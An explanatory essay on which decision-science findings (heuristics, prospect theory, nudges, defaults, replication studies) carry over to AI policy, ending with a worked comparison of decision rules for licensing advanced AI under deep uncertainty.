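# Decision science in AI policy and safety: which findings about human judgement carry over

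## What is decision science, and how did it reach AI policy?

Decision science is the study of how people should choose, how they do choose, and how they could choose better. It grew out of economics, mathematics, psychology and public administration. Most of it concerns choices under uncertainty, where nobody knows how an option will turn out. Governments have applied its findings to pension enrolment, benefit applications and tax forms. Several now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to study how officials use chatbots or how far investors trust automated advice.

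Many of the classic experiments, though, gave students short written problems. Regulators who draft AI rules and engineers who supervise AI systems do different work under different pressures, so it is an open question whether any given finding holds for them.

### Three separate jobs

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish normative, descriptive and prescriptive work by how each uses a rule of consistency. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. A normative theorist takes that rule as an axiom and works out what follows. A psychologist doing descriptive work observes that most people sometimes break the rule and looks for the reason, which may be that they attend to different features in each comparison. A prescriptive analyst whose client cannot decide between A and C may invent an option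 B that the client can easily compare with both, and then apply the rule. Bell and colleagues warn that a different invented option might have led the same client to the opposite choice.

A descriptive model is good if it matches the choices people make, a normative model if it is an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive model if it helps people decide better. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, characterise prescriptive work as using normative models while taking account of the limits of human judgement. The distinction matters for policy because descriptive evidence that a bias exists does not show that a prescriptive rule to counter it will help.

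The main normative standard is expected utility. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each outcome x a probability p and a utility u (a number for how much she values it), multiplies the two and adds up the products:

EU(option) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

She then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose she can have £400 for certain or toss a fair coin for £900, and her utility is the square root of the sum she receives. The certain £400 has a utility of 20. The coin toss gives her a half chance of 30 and a half chance of 0, for a total of 15. She should take the £400, although the toss is worth £450 on average. So this standard treats inconsistency as an error, but not a dislike of risk.

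Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* traces the theory to the logical analysis of games of chance and stresses that it began as a model of an ideal decision-maker, not of real people. Bell and colleagues favour it as a practical aid to making decisions, but they concede that they can cite no trial in which fifty randomly chosen decision-makers who learned it did better in life than fifty others who did not.

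### Simon and the limits of calculation

Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and public administration, doubted that real people could meet the standard. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he pointed out that it requires people to rank all the outcomes and assign them definite probabilities. He found no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex.

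His doubts went back to a 1934–5 field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department jointly managed the playgrounds and kept disagreeing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, the two managers should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that they could not, because nobody had a way to measure it. One manager thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other as a place where adults guided children's play.

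Bounded rationality is choice with limited time, information and ability to calculate. Simon's account has two parts, search and satisficing. A person decides how good an option she should aim for, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first one that is good enough. In his example, a homeowner has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She sells to the first buyer who meets her price, without needing a probability distribution of future offers. With experience, she raises her aspiration level when good options are plentiful and lowers it when they are scarce.

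Limiting a search can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that eight further moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

Satisficing began as a description of how people behave, but it can also be advice. Bell and colleagues accept that an adviser may do better to recommend a good-enough rule when the full calculation is too complicated to set up. Simon saw the same choice in management research, where an analyst can find the best solution to a simplified problem or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general.

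### Rules of thumb and their errors

Simon had shown that people must simplify. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) examined how people simplify when they judge probabilities, and which errors follow. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as probability theory. Tversky and Kahneman documented the errors that three heuristics lead to, but they also called heuristics "quite useful" in general, which later accounts of the work often omit.

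People who use representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Half the subjects were told the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for the first pool as for the second. Both groups gave essentially the same answers. Subjects used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch to read, but a sketch with no useful information moved their estimate to 50 per cent.

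Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Subjects who heard a list of well-known men and women thought it included more of whichever sex had the more famous names. Anchoring is the habit of starting from a number that happens to be at hand and adjusting too little. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

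A complex system such as a nuclear reactor fails if any essential part fails, so the overall risk can be high even when each part is reliable. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that people underestimate this overall risk because they anchor on the small risk of a single part. This was a fairly long inference from a betting experiment with marbles, in which most subjects preferred a 50 per cent chance of drawing a red marble in one draw to a 52 per cent chance of drawing at least one in seven draws from a bag with 10 per cent red marbles.

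### Gains, losses and wording

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is a descriptive alternative to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, give the value of a simple gamble as w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where x and y are outcomes and p and q their probabilities. Unlike in expected utility, the value v depends on gains and losses from a reference point instead of on final outcomes, and a decision weight w replaces the plain probability.

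The value curve flattens in both directions, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, meaning that losing a sum generally hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. This loss aversion is why many people refuse a fair bet on a coin toss. People also give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Tversky and Kahneman presented all this as an approximation that does not fit everybody. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended the model to gambles with any number of outcomes and allowed separate weights for gains and losses.

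Wording can shift the reference point, and people's choices may shift with it. In the disease problem of 1981, 152 students imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 students saw the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although it is the same program as A.

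The majority preference reverses even though the consequences are identical, which is inconsistent. Neither preference is irrational on its own, and neither was taking the £400. Under prospect theory, people who read "saved" compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, so they see every outcome as a gain, and the flattening curve leads them to prefer a sure thing. When the wording is "die", they compare the outcomes with zero deaths and see every one as a loss, so the same flattening leads them to prefer a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

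The size of the effect varies with the problem. Bell and colleagues describe a study by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky in which patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two therapies. One therapy carried no risk of death during treatment but left fewer people alive after five years. When shown figures for deaths, 61 per cent chose it, compared with 37 per cent when shown figures for survivors. This gap of 24 points is less than half the gap in the disease problem. When people saw both sets of figures, their answers were much closer to those from the death figures than to those from the survival figures.

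Strictly, a framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Many writers use the term more loosely. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), for example, applies it to an experiment with a South African lender's letters. A photograph of a smiling woman in the letters raised loan take-up among male clients as much as a cut of 4 percentage points in the monthly interest rate, but the photograph did not restate the terms of the loan. Emphasis framing also falls outside the strict definition. If one campaigner stresses the medical promise of AI and another its dangers, their audiences receive different information, so a change of opinion need not be a mistake.

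### Defaults, nudges and the units that spread them

Governments applied these ideas largely through defaults and nudges. A default is the option that applies when nobody acts, and the default effect is people's tendency to end up with an option because it is the default. For example, automatic enrolment in a workplace pension puts employees in the plan unless they decline. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge in 2008 as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't one, since it removes an option.

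By that definition, a pension default seems to be a nudge, provided that leaving the plan is easy. The National Academies committee says it is not, because automatic enrolment constrains people's choices by making them decline actively. This disagreement affects how one reads the evidence. The committee cites automatic pension deductions as a case of extremely large gains, but also grants that many behavioural studies find comparatively small effects, which it says can still be large relative to their cost. Someone who cites pensions to show that "nudges work" and then proposes an on-screen reminder is relying on an effect size from a different kind of intervention.

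The United Kingdom's Behavioural Insights Team, founded in 2010, is widely considered the first government nudge unit. Countries including Germany, Japan, Peru, Singapore and the United States later set up their own, as did companies, health systems and international organisations.

AI is now part of their work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, gives several examples. Its overview for governments, *Behavioural science*, reports that the British Cabinet Office built a toolkit for spotting hidden risks in how officials use AI. In a case involving 6,000 government staff with tools such as ChatGPT, the toolkit identified biased messaging and staff who felt replaced. Identifying these problems is useful, but it doesn't show that the toolkit reduced them.

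The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, found that people were most likely to follow investment advice when it came from a human adviser who used AI, with no clear preference between a human alone and an AI alone. The OECD takes this as a sign that combining human and AI advice could raise trust and compliance. It might, but following advice only helps people if the advice is good, and people may also rely too heavily on automated output (automation bias). The finding is about how people behave, so it does not yet show which arrangement a regulator should recommend.

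The Behavioural Insights Team, now a limited company, argues in *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) that casual experiments with AI become habits, that these habits shape workflows, and that status quo bias, the preference for a familiar option, then locks those workflows in even when better tools appear. It supports this with analogies to the QWERTY keyboard, social media and smartphones. The analogies make the argument plausible but don't measure how strong the lock-in is for AI.

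The same publication warns that AI encourages people to "satisfice", Simon's term, by which it means accepting the easiest good-enough answer and gradually thinking less for themselves. Simon saw satisficing as a sensible way to cope with limits. The evidence for the warning includes a study of 666 people that found a negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical thinking, and a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described their own habits. That correlation could equally arise because people who think less critically use AI more often.

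### Four conditions for carrying a finding over

Researchers call this the problem of external validity: whether a result from one place and one group of people holds in another. Behavioural findings are especially exposed to it. The National Academies committee concludes that the specific context of a decision can strongly influence the choice, and it lists unrepresentative samples among the recurring criticisms of the field. A finding has a good claim to carry over to AI policy when it meets four conditions, which are a working test and not an agreed standard:

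1. The original result is robust.
2. The new task has the same structure as the old one.
3. The decision-makers have similar incentives, experience and feedback.
4. Somebody has measured the effect in the new setting.

Robustness comes first because a finding that doesn't replicate can't be carried over. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and grossly overestimated how well results from them would replicate. That is a good reason to look at later attempts to repeat the classic experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's own.

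When applying a finding to a new decision, the structure of the decision matters more than surface resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair was the sure gain with the risky loss, which 73 per cent chose. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair, which is better by $10 whether one wins or loses. When the experimenters made the comparison plain by adding up the sums and offering each pair as a single package, all 86 people in a new group chose the better one. Most AI rules differ from the disease problem at least as much as these two versions differ from each other, because there are seldom just two options and the probabilities are not given.

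Professionals with something at stake may sometimes do better than students, but payment did not prevent anchoring, and people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. The 1974 article describes flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. They concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an exceptional landing, good or bad, tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says. The value of experience in overseeing an AI system therefore depends on what the overseer could have learned from it. An overseer who rarely finds out whether an approval was right may have learned very little.

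Direct measurement matters most, because a sound trial in the new setting can be enough on its own, while the other three conditions only support an educated guess until someone runs a trial. Often no one has run one. For example, many AI companies attach disclaimers that remind users to check a machine's answers, but the Behavioural Insights Team knows of no test of whether these disclaimers have any effect. Simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones. The OECD reports that when the United Arab Emirates' Behavioural Science Group and Technology Innovation Institute tested messages on AI personas, the personas could identify the most effective messages but often overestimated how large the effect would be.

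## How well have the classic findings held up?

Some classic findings have held up much better than others. Anchoring has appeared in every large replication. Gain-loss framing has also replicated, at roughly half its original size. Two priming effects disappeared when dozens of research teams tried to reproduce them. The evidence on nudges is less clear, because researchers working from the same data have estimated the average effect size at 0.43 and at 0.04.

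The figures for nudges are effect sizes (d), the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. This lets readers compare studies that measured different things. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Anchoring, framing and priming

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the first Many Labs project. Teams around the world ran 13 short experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, all through the same website. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. The table shows six of the 13.

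| Finding | Original d | Many Labs d |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four separate questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Gain-loss framing (the disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Imagined contact reduces prejudice | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Currency priming | 0.80 | −0.02 |

In the anchoring test, people saw a number that was clearly too high or too low and then estimated a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. All 36 samples showed the anchoring effect on every question. The effect probably hasn't grown since the original study, which used a different design and averaged over 15 questions.

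The framing effect is weaker than Tversky and Kahneman found, but it hardly varied between samples beyond what chance would produce. An effect size of d = 0.60 on the disease problem corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 in their study. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it, is real but small. People were slightly more willing to sit through a football match in freezing weather if they had bought the ticket than if it had been free.

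Priming means briefly exposing people to a symbol or idea to try to shift their attitudes. In the flag experiment, Americans guessed the time of day in photographs, some of which contained a US flag, and then answered political questions. The original researchers had found that the flag made people more conservative. In the currency experiment, a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire had supposedly made people more supportive of the existing social system. Neither effect appeared when the experiments were repeated. The original evidence for both was weak, with 95 per cent confidence intervals running from 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag effect and from 0.05 to 1.54 for the currency effect.

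Klein and colleagues also found that the size of a result depended heavily on which effect a team was testing and hardly at all on which sample it tested. However, the settings differed only modestly, such as a laboratory or home computer, or an American or Polish university. None of the tasks resembled an expert's daily work, and wrong answers had no consequences. The project therefore supports the first condition for carrying a finding over to AI policy, that the original result is robust, but provides little evidence about incentives and experience.

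The next round, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), replicated only 15 of 28 findings by the usual statistical standard, in samples totalling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. A published psychology finding that no one has replicated is therefore much less likely to hold up than anchoring.

### Prospect theory and the argument over losses

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) presented 17 of the 20 choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating little except the currency and the sums. In the original study, 16 of those choices had produced a clear majority preference, and the same preference appeared again in 15. Prospect theory rests mostly on contrasts, which are pairs of choices that together conflict with expected utility, and 12 of 13 contrasts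 replicated. However, 77 per cent of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

The reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses, held up least well. One of the contrasts that test it appeared in only 16 per cent of the countries. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people had no clear preference in either version of that choice, so there was no preference to reverse. That's reasonable, but the 1979 respondents did have a preference in the version with gains.

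Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of all the choices, and expected utility for about 44 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours prospect theory, because that theory also allows every choice that expected utility allows. People who already knew about loss aversion chose almost exactly like everyone else, which is a smaller result but relevant to staff training.

Loss aversion itself is still disputed, and Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their replication does not settle the question. Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that many standard demonstrations confuse a dislike of losses with a reluctance to change anything. Someone who refuses a bet on a fair coin toss may dread losing, or may see no reason to act, since refusing keeps things as they are. Gal and Rucker hold that losses outweigh gains in some contexts but not in others.

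On the other side, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses on average about twice as heavily as gains. The two positions are closer than they look, because the average can be two even if people weigh losses and gains equally in many situations. It seems safe to expect loss aversion in choices between money gambles, but this doesn't justify assuming that any AI rule will meet twice the resistance because it is described as a loss.

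### How large is the average nudge?

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect size of 0.43. A meta-analysis can only include results that somebody wrote up, and trials that find no effect often go unreported, causing a distortion called publication bias.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines two kinds of correction.

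The first kind is a selection model. If researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, the published record has too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. The model uses this imbalance to estimate how much less likely a nonsignificant result was to be published. It then gives extra weight to the published nonsignificant results to make up for the missing ones.

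The second kind uses the size of the studies. A small study reaches significance only if it measures a large effect, so when insignificant results are missing, the remaining small studies report larger effects than the big ones. The analyst plots each effect against its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result), fits a line, and reads off the effect where the standard error is zero, as it would be in an infinitely large study. In the nudge data, the line's slope was 2.10. At that slope, a study with a standard error of 0.2 would report an effect 0.42 higher than a perfectly precise study would, a difference nearly as large as the 0.43.

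Maier and colleagues averaged over many versions of both corrections, giving more weight to versions that predicted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04 (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.14). When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11.

The paper's title overstates some of its results. Across all nudges, the data fitted an average effect and no average effect about equally well. The most precise estimates alone favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect was strong for nudges that only provide information (about 34 to 1) and moderate for those that assist people, for example with reminders (9 to 1). It was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults.

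The true average effect of nudges could be zero even if every nudge had an effect, for example if half raised the desired behaviour by 0.3 and the other half lowered it by 0.3. Maier and colleagues found variation between effects in nearly every category. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) puts the standard deviation of true effects in their model at about 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.04 with that spread, about three nudges in ten have a true effect above 0.2, and about one in five lowers the desired behaviour by more than 0.2.

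A Replication Index blog post questions whether so many nudges backfire, given that 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive. Assuming a bell curve forces a mirror image of negative effects onto the data. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would produce a very similar published record, so the record alone can't show which distribution is right. The post also estimates an average effect of 0.37 among nudges with positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Because that figure excludes failures by design, policymakers shouldn't expect the same effect from a new nudge.

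In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) raise a more basic objection to both averages, 0.43 and 0.04. They looked up the studies with the most extreme results in two categories. The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta on days when they were secretly served bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers, told them that the study involved no nudging. The d is also misleading, as Replication Index explains, because many diners cleared their plates. The amounts they ate therefore barely varied, and dividing by a very small spread produces a very large d. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

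The largest effect for reminders in the meta-analysis came from a trial that sent bedtime texts to 46 teenagers. The trial found no overall effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants. Joe and colleagues conclude that anyone planning a nudge should read the studies closest to it and ignore the average effect. This is good advice for designers of AI warnings, but it is hard to follow when no close studies exist.

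The latest reanalysis shows how much the result can depend on the correction method. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 144 estimates from 91 field studies of household and individual behaviour. The average effect was 0.09 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it, and the data favoured zero by more than 60 to 1. But nearly all the weight had gone to the correction based on study size. With selection models alone, the evidence was inconclusive. Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, for instance because a small team can talk to people in person.

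### Why government trials find less

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids guessing about missing studies by using the complete records of two of the largest nudge units in the United States. It compares the units' 126 randomised trials, most of which had never appeared in a paper, with 26 trials from academic journals. The units' trials covered 23 million people. The outcome was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccination or paying a fine on time. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the government trials.

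DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap between the effects of academic and government nudges to selective publication, which small samples made worse. In their 2020 working paper, they had said it could explain the whole gap. The median academic nudge was tested on 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 percentage points. The median government nudge was tested on 10,006 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points.

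Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points. A typical academic trial will find a significant effect only if chance raises its estimate to roughly 4.4 points, about three times the true effect. If journals publish mainly the trials with significant results, the published average will be far too high. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that a trial without significant results was about a tenth as likely to be published as one with them. Correcting for this lowered the academic average to 3.2 points, though with a wide margin of error.

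Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often met people face to face or redesigned the choice, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails and worked under tighter institutional constraints. Academic involvement alone made no visible difference. Government trials with academics averaged 1.0 point, and trials by the unit that worked without them averaged 1.7.

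An extra 1.4 points is still worth having when the starting level is 17 per cent and rewording a letter costs almost nothing. The figure also probably underestimates what behavioural science can do, because the units could rarely change a default and the analysis left out the one trial that did. But a reminder on a chatbot's screen is more like a reworded letter than a face-to-face meeting, so a point or two is a more sensible first guess for its effect than nine. Experience seems to improve such guesses. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government result, the median forecast was 4 points, while nudge practitioners predicted 1.95.

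### Defaults

Defaults have a better record than most nudges. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect size (d) of 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Individual studies varied much more widely than that interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. Several found no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation, or as something they already had.

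The 0.68 may still be too high. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for the broader category of structural nudges was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. That category mixes defaults with other interventions, such as changes to portion sizes, so the lower estimate doesn't refute the 0.68, but it is a reason not to plan around it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. A software company that sets a default its users dislike should therefore expect a smaller effect than average, at least where switching is easy.

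### Are the biases errors at all?

Even when a bias replicates, it may not be a mistake. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has pressed this objection for decades. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that Tversky and Kahneman had judged people by too narrow a standard. Some statisticians hold that probabilities describe only long-run frequencies. On that view, you can't assign a probability to whether one particular sketch describes an engineer, so a subject who ignores that the sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers has broken no rule of probability.

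He also blamed the tests. Subjects in that experiment had to trust that someone had drawn the sketches at random. When Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) let people draw the sketches from an urn themselves, their answers followed the proportions much more closely.

Gigerenzer's own proposal is ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment where people use it. When nobody knows the probabilities and data are scarce, a rule that ignores some information can predict better than a full calculation. This claim matters when regulators choose between simple and complicated rules.

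His best-known evidence concerns base rates, the background frequency of whatever one is trying to detect. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast cancer screening. One per cent of women in a certain group have cancer. If a woman has it, the chance of a positive test is 80 per cent. If she does not, the chance is 9.6 per cent. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? Bayes' rule gives

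P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 per cent. Many people, including doctors, give answers of 70 per cent or more.

The same facts are easier to handle as natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8 per cent. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Across 15 such problems, the share of correct Bayesian answers rose from 16 per cent with probabilities to 46 per cent with natural frequencies.

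Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that Gigerenzer had misrepresented them. They had never claimed that biases appear under all conditions, and in 1983 they had themselves reported that asking about frequencies reduces one well-known error. They also pointed out that judgements of frequency can be badly biased, as they were with the lists of famous names. People also talk sensibly about the probability of single cases. Hardly anyone would call it meaningless to say that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year.

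Gigerenzer replied in the same year, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that labels such as "representativeness" are too vague to predict which error will occur when. This criticism has some force, because a theory that can explain errors only after they happen is of little use to someone designing a new system.

Later evidence on base rates partly supports each side. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, reviewed 20 years of studies and found that about 4 per cent of people answered correctly when given probabilities, and 24 per cent when given natural frequencies. The format clearly matters, as Gigerenzer said, but about three-quarters of people still get the problem wrong with natural frequencies.

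The remedy works only where there are past cases to count. A company that logs the alarms from an automated monitor can tell its staff that, say, 8 of the last 103 were genuine, but a forecaster estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has no such record.

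## How should rules for AI be chosen when nobody can calculate the best one?

A regulator who must decide whether to license advanced AI models has no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Simon's objection applies here too, because governments can't supply the values and probabilities that expected utility requires for advanced AI, so they need a simpler way to choose.

### Why cost-benefit analysis gets stuck

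The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that risk, where people can measure the probabilities, differs in kind from uncertainty, where they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *Introduction* (Weisbach, 2015) notes that the same problem is also called "deep uncertainty" or "ambiguity".

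This kind of uncertainty can arise because an event is new, because the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or because too many factors influence the result. All three apply to AI. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. People also dispute the outcomes, which could range from human extinction to very large benefits.

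Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes a major blind spot where nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. A missing probability doesn't always matter. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having even at the low end of that range. This reasoning is called breakeven analysis, and it fails when the ranges overlap, for instance when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

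Another option is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the probabilities also depend on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is severe risk and mild risk, each gets a probability of one-half, but splitting severe risk into accidents and misuse raises its total to two-thirds.

Davidson, in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that handing a calculation to an AI system helps when the obstacle is limited computing power, but not when the relevant knowledge emerges only as people act in particular circumstances. He is writing about central planning, but a regulator has a similar problem, because more computing won't reveal the accident rate of a technology that nobody has used yet.

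### Four rules and one table

Suppose a government must choose between strict licensing and light rules for advanced models, and doesn't know whether the risk is severe or mild. The payoffs below are made up, and zero represents today's situation.

| Policy | If the risk is severe | If the risk is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | −40 | 20 |
| Light rules | −100 | 100 |

Expected value needs a probability p that the risk is severe:

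EV(strict licensing) = −40p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 60p

EV(light rules) = −100p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 200p

Light rules and licensing have the same expected value when p, the probability of severe risk, is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A government that puts severe risk at 10 per cent should choose light rules (80 against 14), and one that puts it at 70 per cent should choose licensing (−22 against −40).

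Maximin ignores probabilities and selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −40 under licensing and −100 under light rules, so maximin selects licensing.

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy that minimises the most it could lose by having chosen wrongly. If the risk proves mild, licensing gives 20 where light rules would have given 100, a regret of 80. If the risk proves severe, light rules give −100 where licensing would have given −40, a regret of 60. Light rules have the smaller maximum regret, so the government would choose them.

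To satisfice, the government has to set a standard rather than estimate a probability. If it will accept no outcome worse than −50, only licensing passes. If it requires at least 50 in the mild case, only light rules pass. If it requires both, neither policy passes, and Simon's decision-maker would either lower her standard or keep looking for a third policy.

With two policies and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at even odds, even though it appears to avoid probabilities. Its answer can also change when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose a total ban would give 0 if the risk is severe and −50 if it is mild. Light rules now have a regret of 100 in the severe case, because the ban would have done that much better, while the maximum regret for licensing is still 80. The answer therefore switches from light rules to licensing, although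 the ban ranks last.

The size of the disaster can matter more than the choice of decision rule. If light rules would give −1,000 in the severe case instead of −100, minimax regret and maximin both favour licensing, and so does expected value whenever p is above about 8 per cent. Two people who seem to disagree about how cautious a government should be may actually disagree about how bad the severe case would be.

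### When does it make sense to plan for the worst?

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He listed four conditions that could make it attractive: (1) the worst cases are very bad and not improbable; (2) they are highly improbable but so bad that avoiding them is still worth the cost on average; (3) regulators face Knightian uncertainty; or (4) the probabilities have "fat tails", which make extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already justify precaution under the first two conditions, so the case for a separate rule rests mostly on Knightian uncertainty.

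Sunstein's 2024 article draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who found maximin (choosing the option with the best worst case) most plausible when nobody can assign probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome. Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. But judging whether a threat is realistic requires at least a rough idea of its probability, so his principle doesn't avoid probabilities entirely.

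Advanced AI may well involve unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but the claim that people care little for the gains is harder to defend. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. In the first table, licensing gives up 80 if the risk is mild. Someone who expects much less from AI would replace that 80 with a smaller number and find maximin more reasonable.

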